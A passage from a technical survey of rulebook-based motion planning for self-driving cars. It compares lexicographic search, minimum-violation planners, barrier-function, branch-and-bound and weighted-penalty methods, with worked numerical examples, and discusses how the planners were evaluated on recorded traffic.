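The planner also needs a separate prediction of others' behavior for each plan, which takes computing time. Distelzweig and colleagues reduce the work by making one prediction for each general intent, such as changing lanes early at a certain speed, and using it for all similar trajectories. They assume people respond to what the car seems to be doing rather than to its exact path. This is often reasonable, but in the pedestrian example the planner would have to treat slowing gently and braking hard as different intents, because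 some people respond only to hard braking.

A prediction model trained on recorded traffic can also get cause and effect wrong. Drivers often slow down because someone is about to cross. From this correlation, the model may overestimate how often the car's slowing would cause someone to cross. Ranking plans requires predicting the effects of the car's own actions, which recordings alone may not show.

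### Units that can be averaged

With known outcomes, a rulebook uses only the order of each rule's scores. Averages also depend on their size. Suppose one plan has a 1% chance of hitting someone at 5 m/s, and another has a 0.2% chance of hitting someone at 15 m/s:

| Collision score | 1% chance at 5 m/s | 0.2% chance at 15 m/s | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact speed | 0.05 | 0.03 | second plan |
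| Square of impact speed | 0.25 | 0.45 | first plan |

Both scores rank individual crashes the same way, but they rank the plans differently. Conditional value at risk has the same problem because it is also an average. The worst case and value at risk avoid it, as long as the designer also converts the threshold to the new scale.

Majumdar and Pavone want designers to express all costs in money, so that the numbers have a concrete meaning. They imagine a certification agency that makes a robot's owner deposit enough to cover the damage the robot may cause, and they treat the size of the deposit as the risk. A rulebook doesn't need to put everything in money, because its priorities make it unnecessary to convert discomfort into injuries. But if a rule's scores are averaged, a score twice as high has to mean an outcome twice as bad.

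In Wongpiromsarn's highway example, the collision rule scores each scenario by the greatest depth to which the outlines of two vehicles overlap. A plan's risk is the average score over the worst 5% of scenarios, and the threshold is 1.5 centimeters. With 200 scenarios, the worst 5% are ten scenarios, so a plan is acceptable even if it leads to a collision with a 15-centimeter overlap in one scenario, as long as there is none in the other 199. The depth of the overlap also doesn't measure how hard the vehicles hit each other.

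## Finding the best trajectory under strict priorities

A planner has a fraction of a second to find an optimal trajectory, often among infinitely many. If the rulebook leaves some priorities open, the usual first step is to refine it until the rules form a total order:

1. Merge each set of equally ranked rules into a single rule, for example with a weighted sum.
2. Put the resulting rules in a line, so that each one comes after all the rules that outrank it. Where this leaves a choice, either order will do.

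As shown earlier, refining a rulebook never adds optimal trajectories, so any trajectory optimal under the total order is also optimal under the original rulebook.

According to Wongpiromsarn, *Formal specification and control synthesis of autonomous robots using rulebooks* proves that every rulebook has such a refinement and shows that rulebooks generalize both temporal-logic planning and optimization-based control when outcomes are certain. Wongpiromsarn, Slutsky and Frazzoli published the paper in IEEE Transactions on Robotics in 2026.

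Refining the rulebook can exclude good options. In the earlier example of a car that could move up to 50 centimeters over the line to gain clearance, ranking the two rules leaves only one end of that range, whichever rule ranks higher. Trying every ranking is impractical with many rules, since ten mutually unranked rules allow more than 3.6 million total orders.

### One rule at a time

Once the rules are ranked from most to least important, the planner can apply them one at a time. It finds the lowest available score on the most important rule and keeps only the trajectories that achieve it. Among those, it finds the lowest score on the next rule, and so on down the list. A trajectory eliminated at one rule ties with the remaining ones on every more important rule but scores worse on that rule, so it is strictly worse than they are. All the trajectories left at the end are optimal.

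With a finite list of candidates, this takes one pass through the list for each rule. A small street network shows how it works. The car has to get from *S* to *G*, and the rulebook has two rules, travel time < no driving across a solid line. Each street has a two-part cost, with the more important rule first:

| Street | Distance across the line | Travel time |
|---|---|---|
| *S* to *A* | 0 m | 40 s |
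| *S* to *B* | 10 m | 10 s |
| *S* to *C* | 0 m | 30 s |
| *A* to *B* | 0 m | 15 s |
| *C* to *B* | 0 m | 20 s |
| *A* to *G* | 5 m | 10 s |
| *B* to *G* | 0 m | 20 s |

There are four routes:

| Route | Total cost |
|---|---|
| *S*, *B*, *G* | (10, 30) |
| *S*, *A*, *G* | (5, 50) |
| *S*, *A*, *B*, *G* | (0, 75) |
| *S*, *C*, *B*, *G* | (0, 70) |

The lowest distance across the line is zero, which leaves the last two routes. The one through *C* is 5 seconds faster, so it is optimal, although it takes more than twice as long as the fastest route.

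### Searching without listing every route

Listing all the routes soon becomes impossible. Twenty junctions in a row, each with a choice of two streets to the next, give more than a million routes. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths, avoids the list by keeping only the best known way to reach each junction. It also works with two-part costs if the planner compares them lexicographically:

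1. From *S*, the car can reach *C* at a cost of (0, 30), *A* at (0, 40) and *B* at (10, 10).
2. *C* has the lowest of these costs, so its cost is final. Going on from *C*, the car reaches *B* at (0, 50), which replaces (10, 10).
3. *A* is next. It offers a way to *B* at (0, 55), which is no improvement, and a way to *G* at (5, 50).
4. *B* is next, at (0, 50). From there the car reaches *G* at (0, 70), which replaces (5, 50).
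5. Only *G* is left, so the search ends with the route through *C* and *B*.

The method relies on both scores being sums over the streets in a route. If one way of reaching *B* is better than another, it stays better whatever streets follow, because adding the same amounts to two costs doesn't change their lexicographic order, so the planner can discard the worse way. It can also treat the lowest remaining cost as final, because no street has a negative cost that would let a detour lower the total later.

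A rule scored by its worst moment can break this. Suppose that the top rule now scores the largest clearance shortfall anywhere on the route, and that travel time still comes second:

| Part of the route | Largest shortfall | Travel time |
|---|---|---|
| First way to *B* | 0.2 m | 50 s |
| Second way to *B* | 0.4 m | 30 s |
| *B* to *G* | 0.5 m | 20 s |

At *B*, the first way is better, so the search discards the second. But the last street has a shortfall of 0.5 meters, which becomes the clearance score of both complete routes. They tie on clearance, and the discarded route would have won because it is 20 seconds faster. The clearance rule does no harm at the bottom of a rulebook, because the route kept at *B* can then do no worse than tie, and no lower rule remains to break the tie.

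Ranking trajectories by average violation is also a problem, because adding the same violation-free stretch to two trajectories can reverse their order. A total violation of 10 over 10 seconds averages 1, which is worse than 15 over 20 seconds, which averages 0.75. After another 100 seconds without a violation, the averages are about 0.09 and 0.13, so the second trajectory now ranks worse.

Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, conclude that Dijkstra's algorithm and related algorithms are unsuitable for the scores that this logic provides, because these can't be split into a score for each step. This conclusion is a little too strong for simple rules. In the clearance example, the planner could first find the smallest possible worst shortfall, 0.5 meters, then delete every street with a larger shortfall and minimize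 travel time on the rest. Or it could record the worst shortfall so far as part of the car's position, so that "at *B*, after 0.2" and "at *B*, after 0.4" become separate places in the graph. This makes the graph larger, and complicated formulas require recording a lot of such information.

### Planners that build their own graph

The planner has to build a graph of trajectories, because a road does not come with one. In *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning*, Reyes Castro, Chaudhari and colleagues (2013) build it by sampling possible states of the car and connecting those that it can drive between. Some of their rules, such as "do not change lanes frequently", depend on what the car did earlier. They handle these with a weighted automaton, a small state machine that tracks the relevant history and adds a penalty for each violation. They proved that the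 result almost surely converges to an optimal trajectory as the number of samples grows, and they ran the planner on an autonomous vehicle system for city trips.

*Minimum-Violation Planning for Autonomous Systems* (2020), by Wongpiromsarn, Slutsky, Frazzoli and Ufuk Topcu, is the direct forerunner of the 2026 journal paper and appeared at the American Control Conference in 2021. Each rule is a temporal logic formula with a weight and a priority, and the planner again builds its graph from samples. Violation costs add up along a path, so the search can compare partial paths as in the street example. To make the search efficient, the researchers restrict the rules to a particular class of formulas, which makes them less flexible than the rules in a rulebook, which can use any score.

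*Minimum-Violation Velocity Planning with Temporal Logic Constraints* (Halder and Althoff, 2022) narrows the problem by planning only the velocity of an autonomous shuttle. The planner breaks less important constraints before more important ones. It uses A*, a variant of Dijkstra's algorithm that estimates the remaining cost to explore promising paths first.

The size of the graph limits all these methods. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) gives the example of a road network with 282 cells, each of which may or may not contain an obstacle. Combining the possible obstacle placements with the car's position gives on the order of 10⁸⁷ states. Planning only a short distance ahead reduced each problem to at most 4,608 states, and a laptop solved one such problem in about 1.5 seconds. The requirements in that example had no priorities, but a prioritized search would involve the same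 number of states. With short horizons, the method may also find no combination of short plans that works, even when a complete plan exists.

### Relaxing the least important rules first

Xiao and colleagues avoid graphs and compute the car's controls directly. The planner works through their ranked classes of equally important rules. It first tries to satisfy every rule. If it can't, it relaxes the least important class and tries again, then moves on to more important ones. With comfort in class 1, lane keeping and the speed limit in class 2, and collisions in class 3, the attempts come in this order:

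| Attempt | Classes the car may violate |
|---|---|
| 1 | none |
| 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 and 2 |
| 5 | 3 |
| 6 | 1 and 3 |
| 7 | 2 and 3 |
| 8 | 1, 2 and 3 |

The car may risk a collision only after every attempt to find a collision-free trajectory has failed. The maximum number of attempts doubles with each added class of rules, so ten classes could require 1,024.

In each attempt, the planner enforces a rule with a control barrier function, which limits how fast the car may approach a violation. In the simplest form, if *b* is the clearance that the car has to spare, the constraint is

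rate of change of *b* + *k* × *b* ≥ 0,

where *k* is a positive constant. With *k* = 1 per second, a car with 3 meters to spare may close the gap at up to 3 m/s, and a car with half a meter to spare at no more than 0.5 m/s. It can never use up the last of the clearance. The planner of Xiao and colleagues needs a more elaborate version, because it controls jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) and steering acceleration, which affect the car's position only indirectly.

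The constraints are linear in the controls, so choosing the controls for one time step is a quadratic program, a kind of optimization problem that computers solve quickly. Each one usually took less than 0.01 seconds in Matlab, so a five-second plan with ten steps per second would need up to half a second per attempt.

Barrier functions also have to be smooth, and the distance between two rectangular cars is not. The researchers cover each rectangle with a row of disks and keep the disks apart. For a car of length *l* and width *w* with no extra clearance, *z* disks need a radius of

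√((*w*/2)² + (*l*/2*z*)²).

Covering a 4.5-by-2-meter car with three equal disks requires a radius of 1.25 meters, so the disks stick out 25 centimeters on each side of the car. Five disks reduce this to about 10 centimeters but add constraints. In a narrow street, the extra width may cause the planner to rule out a trajectory that fits and relax a rule it could have obeyed.

Xiao and colleagues tested the method in three simulated scenes with eight rules. Keeping to the minimum speed was the least important rule, and lane keeping and comfort shared the class above it. Scores run from 0 to 1:

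| Scene | Minimum-speed violation | Lane violation |
|---|---|---|
| 1: a moving car, a parked car and a pedestrian | 0.539 | 0 |
| 2: a moving car, two parked cars and two pedestrians | 0.646 | 0 |
| 3: a moving car, a parked car and two pedestrians, after relaxing more rules | 0.359 | 0.058 |

The planner found no trajectory that satisfied all eight rules in any of the scenes. In the first two, the car slowed down because the required clearance is smaller at lower speeds. If a stationary car gets the worst possible score, a score of 0.539 is equivalent to driving at about 46% of the minimum speed throughout.

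In the third scene, relaxing the minimum speed was also enough, but the car stopped before the parked vehicle and stayed there. The researchers considered this undesirable, so they also relaxed lane keeping and comfort, and the car drove around the vehicle. But stopping was the better trajectory by their own definition, because it broke only the least important rule. The priorities were wrong for this scene, and a person had to override them. A high-ranking rule against getting stuck, like the blockage rule in the obstacle example, would have produced the same maneuver without an override.

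The method also doesn't follow the priorities exactly. The planner enforces the remaining rules strictly, but it weighs the relaxed ones against each other, giving more important classes larger weights. Once lane keeping and minimum speed are both relaxed, the planner may go further over the line if that gains enough speed. The planner also solves one time step at a time, so an attempt may fail only because of the controls it chose earlier. It then relaxes a more important class even though a better trajectory was available.

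### Filtering plans with guaranteed bounds

The algorithm in *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks*, which Wongpiromsarn published in September 2026, needs neither a graph nor smooth formulas. It treats each rule as a black box that takes a plan and returns its risk, and it counts only the excess over the rule's acceptable threshold. Its main assumption is that similar plans have similar risks. For each rule there must be a known number *L* such that

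difference in risk ≤ *L* × distance between the plans.

This lets one evaluation rule out a whole region. Suppose that a plan is just a sideways shift of between 0 and 2 meters, that the threshold is zero and that *L* is 10 per meter. The algorithm divides the range in half and evaluates the middle of each part:

| Range of shifts | Risk in the middle | Lowest possible risk | Highest possible risk |
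|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 m | 12 | 7 | 17 |
| 1 to 2 m | 3 | 0 | 8 |

No shift below 1 meter can have a risk under 7, and the algorithm has already found a plan with a risk of 3. It can therefore discard the entire first half. This technique, known as branch and bound, works in the same way with boxes in several dimensions. For each rule, starting with the most important, the algorithm repeats these steps:

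1. Discard every box whose lowest possible excess is above the best excess found so far.
2. Split the widest remaining box across its longest side and evaluate the two new centers.
3. Once a plan meets the threshold, discard boxes that lie entirely above the threshold, leave alone those that lie entirely within it, and split only the doubtful ones.
4. When the time for this rule runs out or no doubtful boxes are left, pass to the next rule all plans that do at least as well as the best one found.

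The algorithm splits the widest box because it has to find the whole set of good plans before it can apply the next rule to choose among them. Ordinary branch and bound looks for a single best plan, so it concentrates on the most promising box.

The planner can stop the algorithm at any time and get a plan and a gap for each rule. Each gap is an upper bound on how far the plan's excess risk is above the lowest among the plans still under consideration for that rule. Wongpiromsarn proves that these bounds are valid for any amount of computing time. The gaps shrink to zero as computing time increases if the set of plans consists of finitely many boxes and the algorithm samples it well enough.

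A gap on an important rule can still distort the priorities. Suppose that plan *x* has excess risks of (0, 5) on two rules and plan *y* has (0.1, 0), so *x* is better. If time runs out on the first rule when the algorithm has found only *y*, it keeps every plan with an excess of up to 0.1. Both plans then go on to the second rule, where *y* has the lower risk and *x* drops out, although the paper states that the remaining set always contains the exact solutions. The guarantee about the gaps still holds, because the algorithm would report a gap of at least 0.1 for the first rule. When the algorithm finds a plan that meets a rule's threshold, the gap is zero and the problem doesn't arise.

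Wongpiromsarn first tested the algorithm on a mathematical function of two variables with a known minimum, with a limit of 900 steps. It narrowed down the region of possible solutions much faster than ordinary branch and bound. A simple grid search found plans of similar quality but gave no certified gap. The test used only one rule, so it didn't show how the algorithm handles priorities.

The other test was the simulated highway merge described earlier, in which the car moves into a gap between two others at 15 m/s. Eight numbers describe the shape of its path. Avoiding collisions ranks highest, followed by not making the rear driver brake hard, keeping a three-second headway and comfort. The starting plan was a smooth curve that ignored the other cars, and the results were:

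| Rule | Threshold | Excess of the starting plan | Excess of the final plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 1.5 cm | 0 | 0 |
| Rear driver's braking | 2.75 m/s² | 0.28 | 0 |
| Headway | 2 s short | 0 | 0 |
| Comfort | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The algorithm took less than a millisecond to find a plan that met the braking threshold, and it reached its final plan within 22 milliseconds. The time limit was 50 milliseconds, which would allow 20 plans a second but excludes the time for evaluating risk. Each run made about 370 evaluations, and each evaluation of the first three rules involves simulating 200 scenarios, so a run could require tens of thousands of simulated merges. Wongpiromsarn notes that a neural network usually replaces the simulation in practice, which would add its own errors to the bounds.

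The guarantees are also weaker here than in theory. Wongpiromsarn estimated *L* from the steepest changes among randomly chosen pairs of plans and then increased the estimate as a precaution, but the true value could still be higher. Each plan has eight numbers, so halving a box in every dimension produces 256 smaller boxes, and 370 evaluations cover little more than one such split. The comfort score of 0.40 is the best the algorithm found, not a proven minimum. The starting plan was also easy to improve, since it already met the collision and headway thresholds. The headway threshold was lenient, accepting a car one second behind another even though the rule requires three seconds.

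To get a total order, Wongpiromsarn merged the front and rear headway rules by taking the larger violation, and merged the collision rules the same way. Taking the maximum isn't a valid refinement, as the earlier halfhearted swerve example showed. The merging didn't affect the reported result, because the final plan met the thresholds of all the merged rules.

### What exact priorities cost in time

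Halder and colleagues compared optimizing the rules one at a time with optimizing a single number that combines them all in order of priority. They ranked 12 rules in strict order, from the car's physical limits and collisions down to keeping to a schedule, and planned three seconds ahead in 1,750 recorded or simulated traffic scenarios from the CommonRoad benchmark. Both methods used the same solver, which tries random variations of the steering and acceleration, favors the ones that score well and narrows the variations over 20 rounds. The solver makes no assumptions about smoothness. For both methods, they first sorted each rule's scores into a limited number of bins.

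The rule-by-rule version took 4.9 seconds on average, and the combined version took 0.38 seconds. A ratio of about 13 is roughly what one would expect, because the rule-by-rule version solves 12 problems instead of one. It also found no solution in 51.3% of the scenarios. When it did find one, the two versions produced trajectories of nearly identical quality.

The failures were due more to random sampling than to strict priorities. At each step, the solver discarded every sample that didn't match the best scores on the earlier rules, and often none were left. But the previous step's winner always matches those scores, so a solution existed each time. A planner that kept the previous winner as a fallback would still have returned a trajectory, although it might have improved little on the less important rules.

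The methods differ too much for a direct race, since the researchers used different scenes, computers and definitions of run time:

| Method | What it requires | Priorities | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | smooth constraints and a model of the car | exact between enforced and relaxed classes, weighted among relaxed ones | under 0.01 s per time step and attempt |
| Wongpiromsarn | a known limit on how fast each risk changes | exact up to the reported gaps | 0.05 s, without evaluating risk |
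| Halder and colleagues, rule by rule | scores in bins | exact between bins, if the solver finds the best scores | 4.9 s |
| Halder and colleagues, combined | scores in bins | exact between bins, if the solver finds the best score | 0.38 s |

Even the faster version of Halder and colleagues' planner would be too slow for the replanning rate they used in simulation. The simulated car made a new plan every 0.2 seconds, but the planner needed about twice that long to produce one.

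## Approximating strict priorities with one cost function

Engineers who want strict priorities often minimize a single cost instead, because gradient-based solvers need a cost whose slope they can follow, and a rulebook only compares trajectories. Applying the rules one at a time gives the solver a cost at each stage, but it takes several optimizations in every control cycle, which may last only a tenth of a second. According to Hajieghrary and colleagues, fixing the result of each stage also makes it harder to save time by starting from the previous cycle's solution.

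As shown earlier, no single cost function reproduces strict priorities between continuous scores, and large weights work only when the scores come in fixed steps. Converting a rulebook with continuous scores into one cost function therefore changes part of its ranking.

### Rewarding the rules that a trajectory satisfies

An early design kept the priorities but discarded most of the information about how severely a trajectory violates each rule. In *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles*, Veer, Leung and colleagues (2022) number *N* rules from most to least important and rank trajectories by which rules they satisfy. With three rules, a trajectory that satisfies only the first ranks above one that satisfies only the second and third.

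Their planner maximizes a reward, so higher numbers are better here. Let ρᵢ be the degree to which a trajectory satisfies rule *i*, which is negative if the trajectory breaks the rule. The reward is

*R* = sum over all rules of [*a*ᴺ⁻ⁱ⁺¹ × step(ρᵢ) + ρᵢ/*N*],

where step(ρᵢ) is 1 if the trajectory satisfies the rule and 0 if it doesn't. Veer and colleagues prove that a better-ranked trajectory always gets a higher reward, provided that *a* is greater than 2 and every ρᵢ lies between −*a*/2 and *a*/2. With three rules and *a* = 2.01, satisfying the first rule adds 8.12, and satisfying the other two adds 4.04 + 2.01 = 6.05. The difference is 2.07. The remaining part of the formula, the average of the ρᵢ, can differ by at most 2.01 between two trajectories, so it can't reverse the order.

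Like the error value discussed earlier, this ranking treats a crash at 1 m/s and one at 15 m/s as the same violation. Severity counts only between trajectories that satisfy the same rules, and there every rule has equal weight. Suppose that two trajectories both end in a collision and both stay in lane:

| Trajectory | Collision rule | Lane rule | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | −0.5 | 0.2 | −0.15 |
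| *y* | −0.7 | 0.5 | −0.10 |

Trajectory *y* gets the higher reward because it is better centered in its lane, although its collision is worse.

The steps also leave a gradient-based solver with almost no slope, so Veer and colleagues replace each one with a sigmoid, a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1 around the threshold. Their proof doesn't cover this version, which can misrank trajectories that barely satisfy or barely break a rule. Take two rules, with *a* = 2.01 and the steepness they use to plot the reward. A trajectory that barely satisfies the first rule (ρ₁ = 0.01) and breaks the second (ρ₂ = −0.5) gets a reward of 2.08. One that barely breaks the first (−0.01) and satisfies the second (0.5) gets a higher reward, 3.97.

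The smooth reward has many local peaks, so the planner first scores 7,776 rough trajectories and then improves the best one with ten solver steps. It may still miss the best trajectory overall. In six simulated scenarios, planning took about 0.1 seconds on average and at most 0.133. When a stationary car blocked the lane, the planner used the left lane if there was a gap, used the shoulder if there was none, and stopped if its own car was moving slowly enough. It needed no retuning between scenarios, but it was given the other vehicles' future movements.

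Later researchers combined similar ideas with machine learning. In *RuleFuser* (2024), a planner with ranked rules and a planner trained to imitate people score the same candidate trajectories. The ranked rules get more weight when a scene is less like the training data. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) uses priority levels like those in a rulebook to set the weights in a reward for training a driving system. *RefineDrive* (2026) uses a reward that is always higher for trajectories that pass a set of hard safety checks than for those that fail. The reward counts progress only for trajectories that pass and ranks the others by how unsafe they are, so good progress can't compensate for a worse crash.

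Halder and colleagues keep more of the ranking in the combined cost that made their planner 13 times faster. They sort each rule's scores into numbered bins and join the bin numbers, in binary, into one long number that starts with the most important rule. In their overtaking example, collisions take one binary digit, progress three and lane keeping two. A trajectory that collides, falls in bin 4 for progress and stays in lane costs

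1 × 32 + 4 × 4 + 0 = 48.

The worst trajectory without a collision has a cost of only 6 × 4 + 3 = 27. The cost preserves the exact order of the binned scores, and the 12 rules in the main test need 52 binary digits, few enough for double-precision arithmetic. But the cost is flat within each bin and jumps at the edges, so gradient-based solvers cannot minimize it, and the paper's planner relies on random sampling instead.

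### Changing the weights during the search

Lexicographic Descent, the method of Penlington and colleagues, keeps a smooth weighted sum but changes its weights while the solver is running. With the rules numbered from most to least important, the cost at step *k* is

*r*₁(*x*) + *w*₂(*k*) *r*₂(*x*) + *w*₃(*k*) *r*₃(*x*) + …

All the weights shrink toward zero as *k* grows, each faster than the one before it. The cost ranks any two trajectories as the rulebook does once *k* is large enough. The *k* required depends on the pair, and in general no single *k* is large enough for all pairs.

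The solver starts with moderate weights, then alternates between improving the trajectory a little and lowering the weights of the less important rules. The less important rules can therefore influence the search from the start, which they can't do when the solver optimizes one rule at a time.

Penlington and colleagues prove that the search approaches the stationary points of the top rule, where no small permitted change would improve the score at first order. The proof requires that:

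- the set of possible controls is convex, closed and bounded
- every rule has a continuous slope
- the weights of the less important rules eventually stop rising
- each round of the search lowers the current cost by enough.

The second condition excludes yes/no scores, and collision rules usually need smoothing to meet it. The result is also much weaker than reaching an optimal trajectory, since a stationary point may be only a local optimum or not an optimum at all. The theorem gives no guarantee about the less important rules. The rule-by-rule method has the same guarantee.

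The weights must not shrink too quickly. Where the top rule is satisfied, only the other rules can move the trajectory, and they move it less and less as their weights fall. If a weight falls as 1/1.1ᵏ at step *k*, its values over all steps add up to only 10, so the total movement is limited and the search may stop too early. If it falls as 1/(1 + 0.1*k*) instead, the sum grows without bound, which removes this limit.

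The researchers illustrate this with two numbers, *u* and *v*, in place of a trajectory. The top rule scores (*v*² − 1)², which is zero along the lines *v* = 1 and *v* = −1. The other rule scores (*u* − 1)² + (*v* − 2)², so the best point is (1, 1), with scores of 0 and 1. The point (1, −1) is a trap, with scores of 0 and 9. From 10,000 random starting points, the results were:

| Weight of the second rule at step *k* | Searches that reached the best point |
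|---|---|
| 1/1.1ᵏ | 2.5% |
| 1/(1 + 0.1*k*) | 73.5% |
| 1/(*k* + 1)^¼ | 100% |

The slowest schedule did best because it kept the second rule's influence strong long enough to move every search out of the wrong valley. Penlington and colleagues caution that slow schedules may not work on other problems.

A slow schedule also leaves the priorities weak when a planner has to stop early. In the driving tests, the solver took 480 steps per plan, and at step *k* each rule's weight was (*k* + 1)^⅛ times the next rule's. By the last step, this ratio had reached only about 2.2, which gave the five rules weights of roughly 22, 10, 4.7, 2.2 and 1. The final cost function was therefore an ordinary weighted sum that only mildly favored the higher-priority rules.

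In tests on 15 versions of a scene where a vehicle cuts in and joins a traffic jam, Lexicographic Descent changed lanes 14 times to reach its destination sooner, while the rule-by-rule method always stayed in the jam. Arrival time ranked above lane keeping. If differences of up to 0.001 on each rule are ignored, Lexicographic Descent had the better trajectory in 13 versions. In the other two, it briefly exceeded the speed limit or ended up on the shoulder. Across all 15 versions, the rule-by-rule method had lower average violations of the three most important rules.

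In 150 ordinary scenes, Lexicographic Descent had lower average violations than the rule-by-rule method on all five rules. The rule-by-rule method's averages were higher because of a few bad failures, including two scenes in which it left the road and stopped. These results support considering all the rules throughout the search, but they don't show that Lexicographic Descent enforces strict priorities within 480 steps.

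### Four tiers of penalties

The W-SQP controller, which Hajieghrary and colleagues published in July 2026, uses fixed weights and does not aim for strict priorities. It plans three seconds ahead, in 30 time steps, and makes a new plan every 0.1 seconds. The researchers, most of them at the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics, sort nine families of rules into four tiers:

| Tier | Rule families | Penalty weight |
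|---|---|---|
| 1: safety | collision avoidance, road boundary | 10⁸ |
| 2: regulation | speed limit, traffic lights, route | 10⁵ |
| 3: comfort | braking, jerk, sideways acceleration | 10² |
| 4: efficiency | headway | 1 |

Each tier has one slack per time step, which is the amount by which the car may break the rules in that tier. If *sⱼₖ* is the slack of tier *j* at step *k*, every rule in the tier must satisfy

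violation at step *k* ≤ *sⱼₖ*,

and the cost includes

sum over all tiers and steps of (weight of tier *j*) × *sⱼₖ*².

The rest of the cost penalizes abrupt control and departures from a reference path. Only the limits on acceleration, steering and speed are hard constraints.

Sharing slacks keeps the problem small because it takes only 120 of them, instead of one for every constraint. But each slack only has to cover the largest violation in its tier, so smaller ones add nothing to the penalty. This is the flaw of taking a maximum, described earlier, and mixed units make it worse. The collision rule compares squared distances between vehicle centers, with a required distance of 3 meters. If the centers are 2.5 meters apart, the violation is 3² − 2.5² = 2.75 square meters. The road-boundary rule is in the same tier but measures violations in meters, so at that time step the car could go 2.75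 meters past the boundary limit without adding to the slack penalty. Hajieghrary and colleagues acknowledge the mixed units and suggest dividing each violation by its threshold.

They describe the result as a bias toward priority because the solver minimizes all four tiers together, so a large enough gain in one tier can outweigh a violation in a higher one. The safety weight is 1,000 times the regulation weight, but since the penalties are squared, a regulation violation only has to be about 32 times as large as a safety violation (√1,000) to cost as much. Between comfort and efficiency, where the weights differ by a factor of 100, the violations only have to differ by a factor of 10. For one time step, compare two ways of breaking a rule:

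- 5 centimeters past the road-boundary limit: 10⁸ × 0.05² = 250,000
- 2 m/s above the speed limit: 10⁵ × 2² = 400,000

The controller prefers the first, although the road boundary is in the higher tier.

Squaring also makes very small violations almost free. The slope of the penalty is 2 × weight × *s*, which is zero when *s* is zero, so the first tiny violation costs next to nothing. Suppose that every meter past a limit saves 1,000 elsewhere in the cost. The total change is then

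weight × *s*² − 1,000*s*,

which is lowest at *s* = 500/weight. The car therefore breaks the rule a little whatever the weight, by 5 micrometers at a weight of 10⁸ and by 5 meters at a weight of 10². A penalty that rises in a straight line would prevent this. At any weight above 1,000 per meter, the first millimeter would cost more than it saves, and the car would stay within the limit. Hajieghrary and colleagues chose squares because the solver worked much more reliably with them.

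### Comparing the guarantees

| Design | What it keeps | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Veer and colleagues, with steps | exact priorities based on which rules are satisfied | priorities based on severity, and a useful slope |
| Veer and colleagues, smoothed | a useful slope | exact priorities near each threshold |
| Halder and colleagues, combined | exact priorities between bins | differences within a bin, and a useful slope |
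| Penlington and colleagues | the right order for any given pair, after enough steps | strict priorities if the search stops early |
| Hajieghrary and colleagues | hard limits on acceleration, steering and speed | strict priorities between tiers |

Losing information about severity matters most when a crash is unavoidable, because the rulebook is then supposed to pick the least harmful one. The reward with steps can't put the severity of the crash first. The combined cost could do so with enough bins, but Halder and colleagues gave all collisions the same score in their tests. W-SQP's collision rule scores how close the vehicles come but ignores their speed, so it doesn't directly reward braking before impact. A better-designed rule could correct this without changing the solver.

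### W-SQP in recorded traffic

Hajieghrary and colleagues tested W-SQP on 150 scenes chosen for their complexity from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, in a simulation where surrounding vehicles reacted to the car. The median planning time was 28 milliseconds, and the longest was 5.74 seconds. Limiting solver time to 90 milliseconds reduced the longest planning time to 104 milliseconds, but the solver then stopped early in about 12% of cases and returned the best plan it had found.

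A separate program evaluated the drives against 25 rules and compared them with a replay of the human driver. The average difference mentioned earlier, −0.04 percentage points on 16 safety and traffic rules, comes from the runs without the time limit and has a 95% confidence interval from −1.07 to +0.52. With the limit, W-SQP's average compliance was 0.4 points higher than the replay's.

The average hides losses of 2.9 points on keeping off surfaces not meant for driving, 2.3 on the speed limit and 2.1 on staying within the drivable area. Gains on other rules offset them, including 2.6 points on following distance. But the evaluator ranks both road-surface rules above following distance, so under a rulebook that gain could not make up for losses on either of them. An average over 16 rules is itself a weighted sum, so it can't show whether the controller respected the priorities.

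Hajieghrary and colleagues attribute some of the top tier's incomplete compliance to the squared penalty, but at a weight of 10⁸ that effect should usually be tiny. The shared slack, simplified geometry and imperfect solutions seem more likely causes of the losses on road surfaces.

The tiers appear to help. When the researchers set all four weights to 10⁴, the average difference from the replay grew from −0.04 to −0.91 points. With all four at 10⁸, it was −1.03. This suggests that the order of the weights matters more than their size, but the improvement from using tiers is less than a point, and the researchers measured it on a single dataset.

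Twelve of the evaluator's 25 rules had no dedicated term in the controller, including the rules on stop signs, yielding at crosswalks and yielding to traffic with priority. W-SQP still scored 98.8% on stop signs and 93.9% on crosswalks, close to the replay's scores. The evaluator divides violations by all time steps, including those where a rule doesn't apply, so a rule that rarely applies gets a high score almost automatically. In other cases, the car complied incidentally while following a different rule. The high scores therefore give little reason to expect the car to stop at a stop sign in a new scene.

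### Rules tied to the recorded driver

Two of the 25 rules measured how closely the car followed the recorded drive. One required the car to stay within 2.4 meters of the human driver's position at each moment, and the other required it to stay within 4 meters of that position and 0.4 radians of the human driver's heading. The replay automatically scores 100% on both.

Hajieghrary and colleagues use an example to show why these scores don't belong in a measure of driving quality. On an empty road with two lanes in the same direction, one car repeats the recorded drive, and another makes the same movements in the neighboring lane. The second car breaks the rules on resemblance to the recorded drive but does as well as the first on every other rule. An average that included the resemblance rules would therefore rate it as the worse driver.

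They therefore reported the two rules separately, which changed the overall result. Ignoring differences of up to half a point, W-SQP did worse than the replay in 44 scenes and better in 32 on the average of all 25 rules. On the 16 safety and traffic rules alone, it did worse in 30 and better in 34. Two simpler planners also lost far more on the rules about resemblance than on the other 16.

Even with the scores separated, W-SQP still depends on the recording. It uses the human's recorded drive as its reference path, and its route rule penalizes straying more than 2 meters from that path. The reference has a low weight, and the researchers explain that the dataset offers no other way to tell the controller where to go. But the recording also shows how the human handled each traffic situation, so following it loosely may have helped W-SQP comply with the other rules. On a real road, the controller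 would need a route from a map, which wouldn't include a human's path around a parked van.

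## How well rulebooks match people's judgements of driving

Researchers can show people two drives through the same scene and ask which is better, instead of comparing a car with one recorded driver. Helou and colleagues, most of them at Motional, did this in 2021 and released the answers as a public dataset called Reasonable Crowd. They used it to test a rulebook that experts had written without seeing the data.

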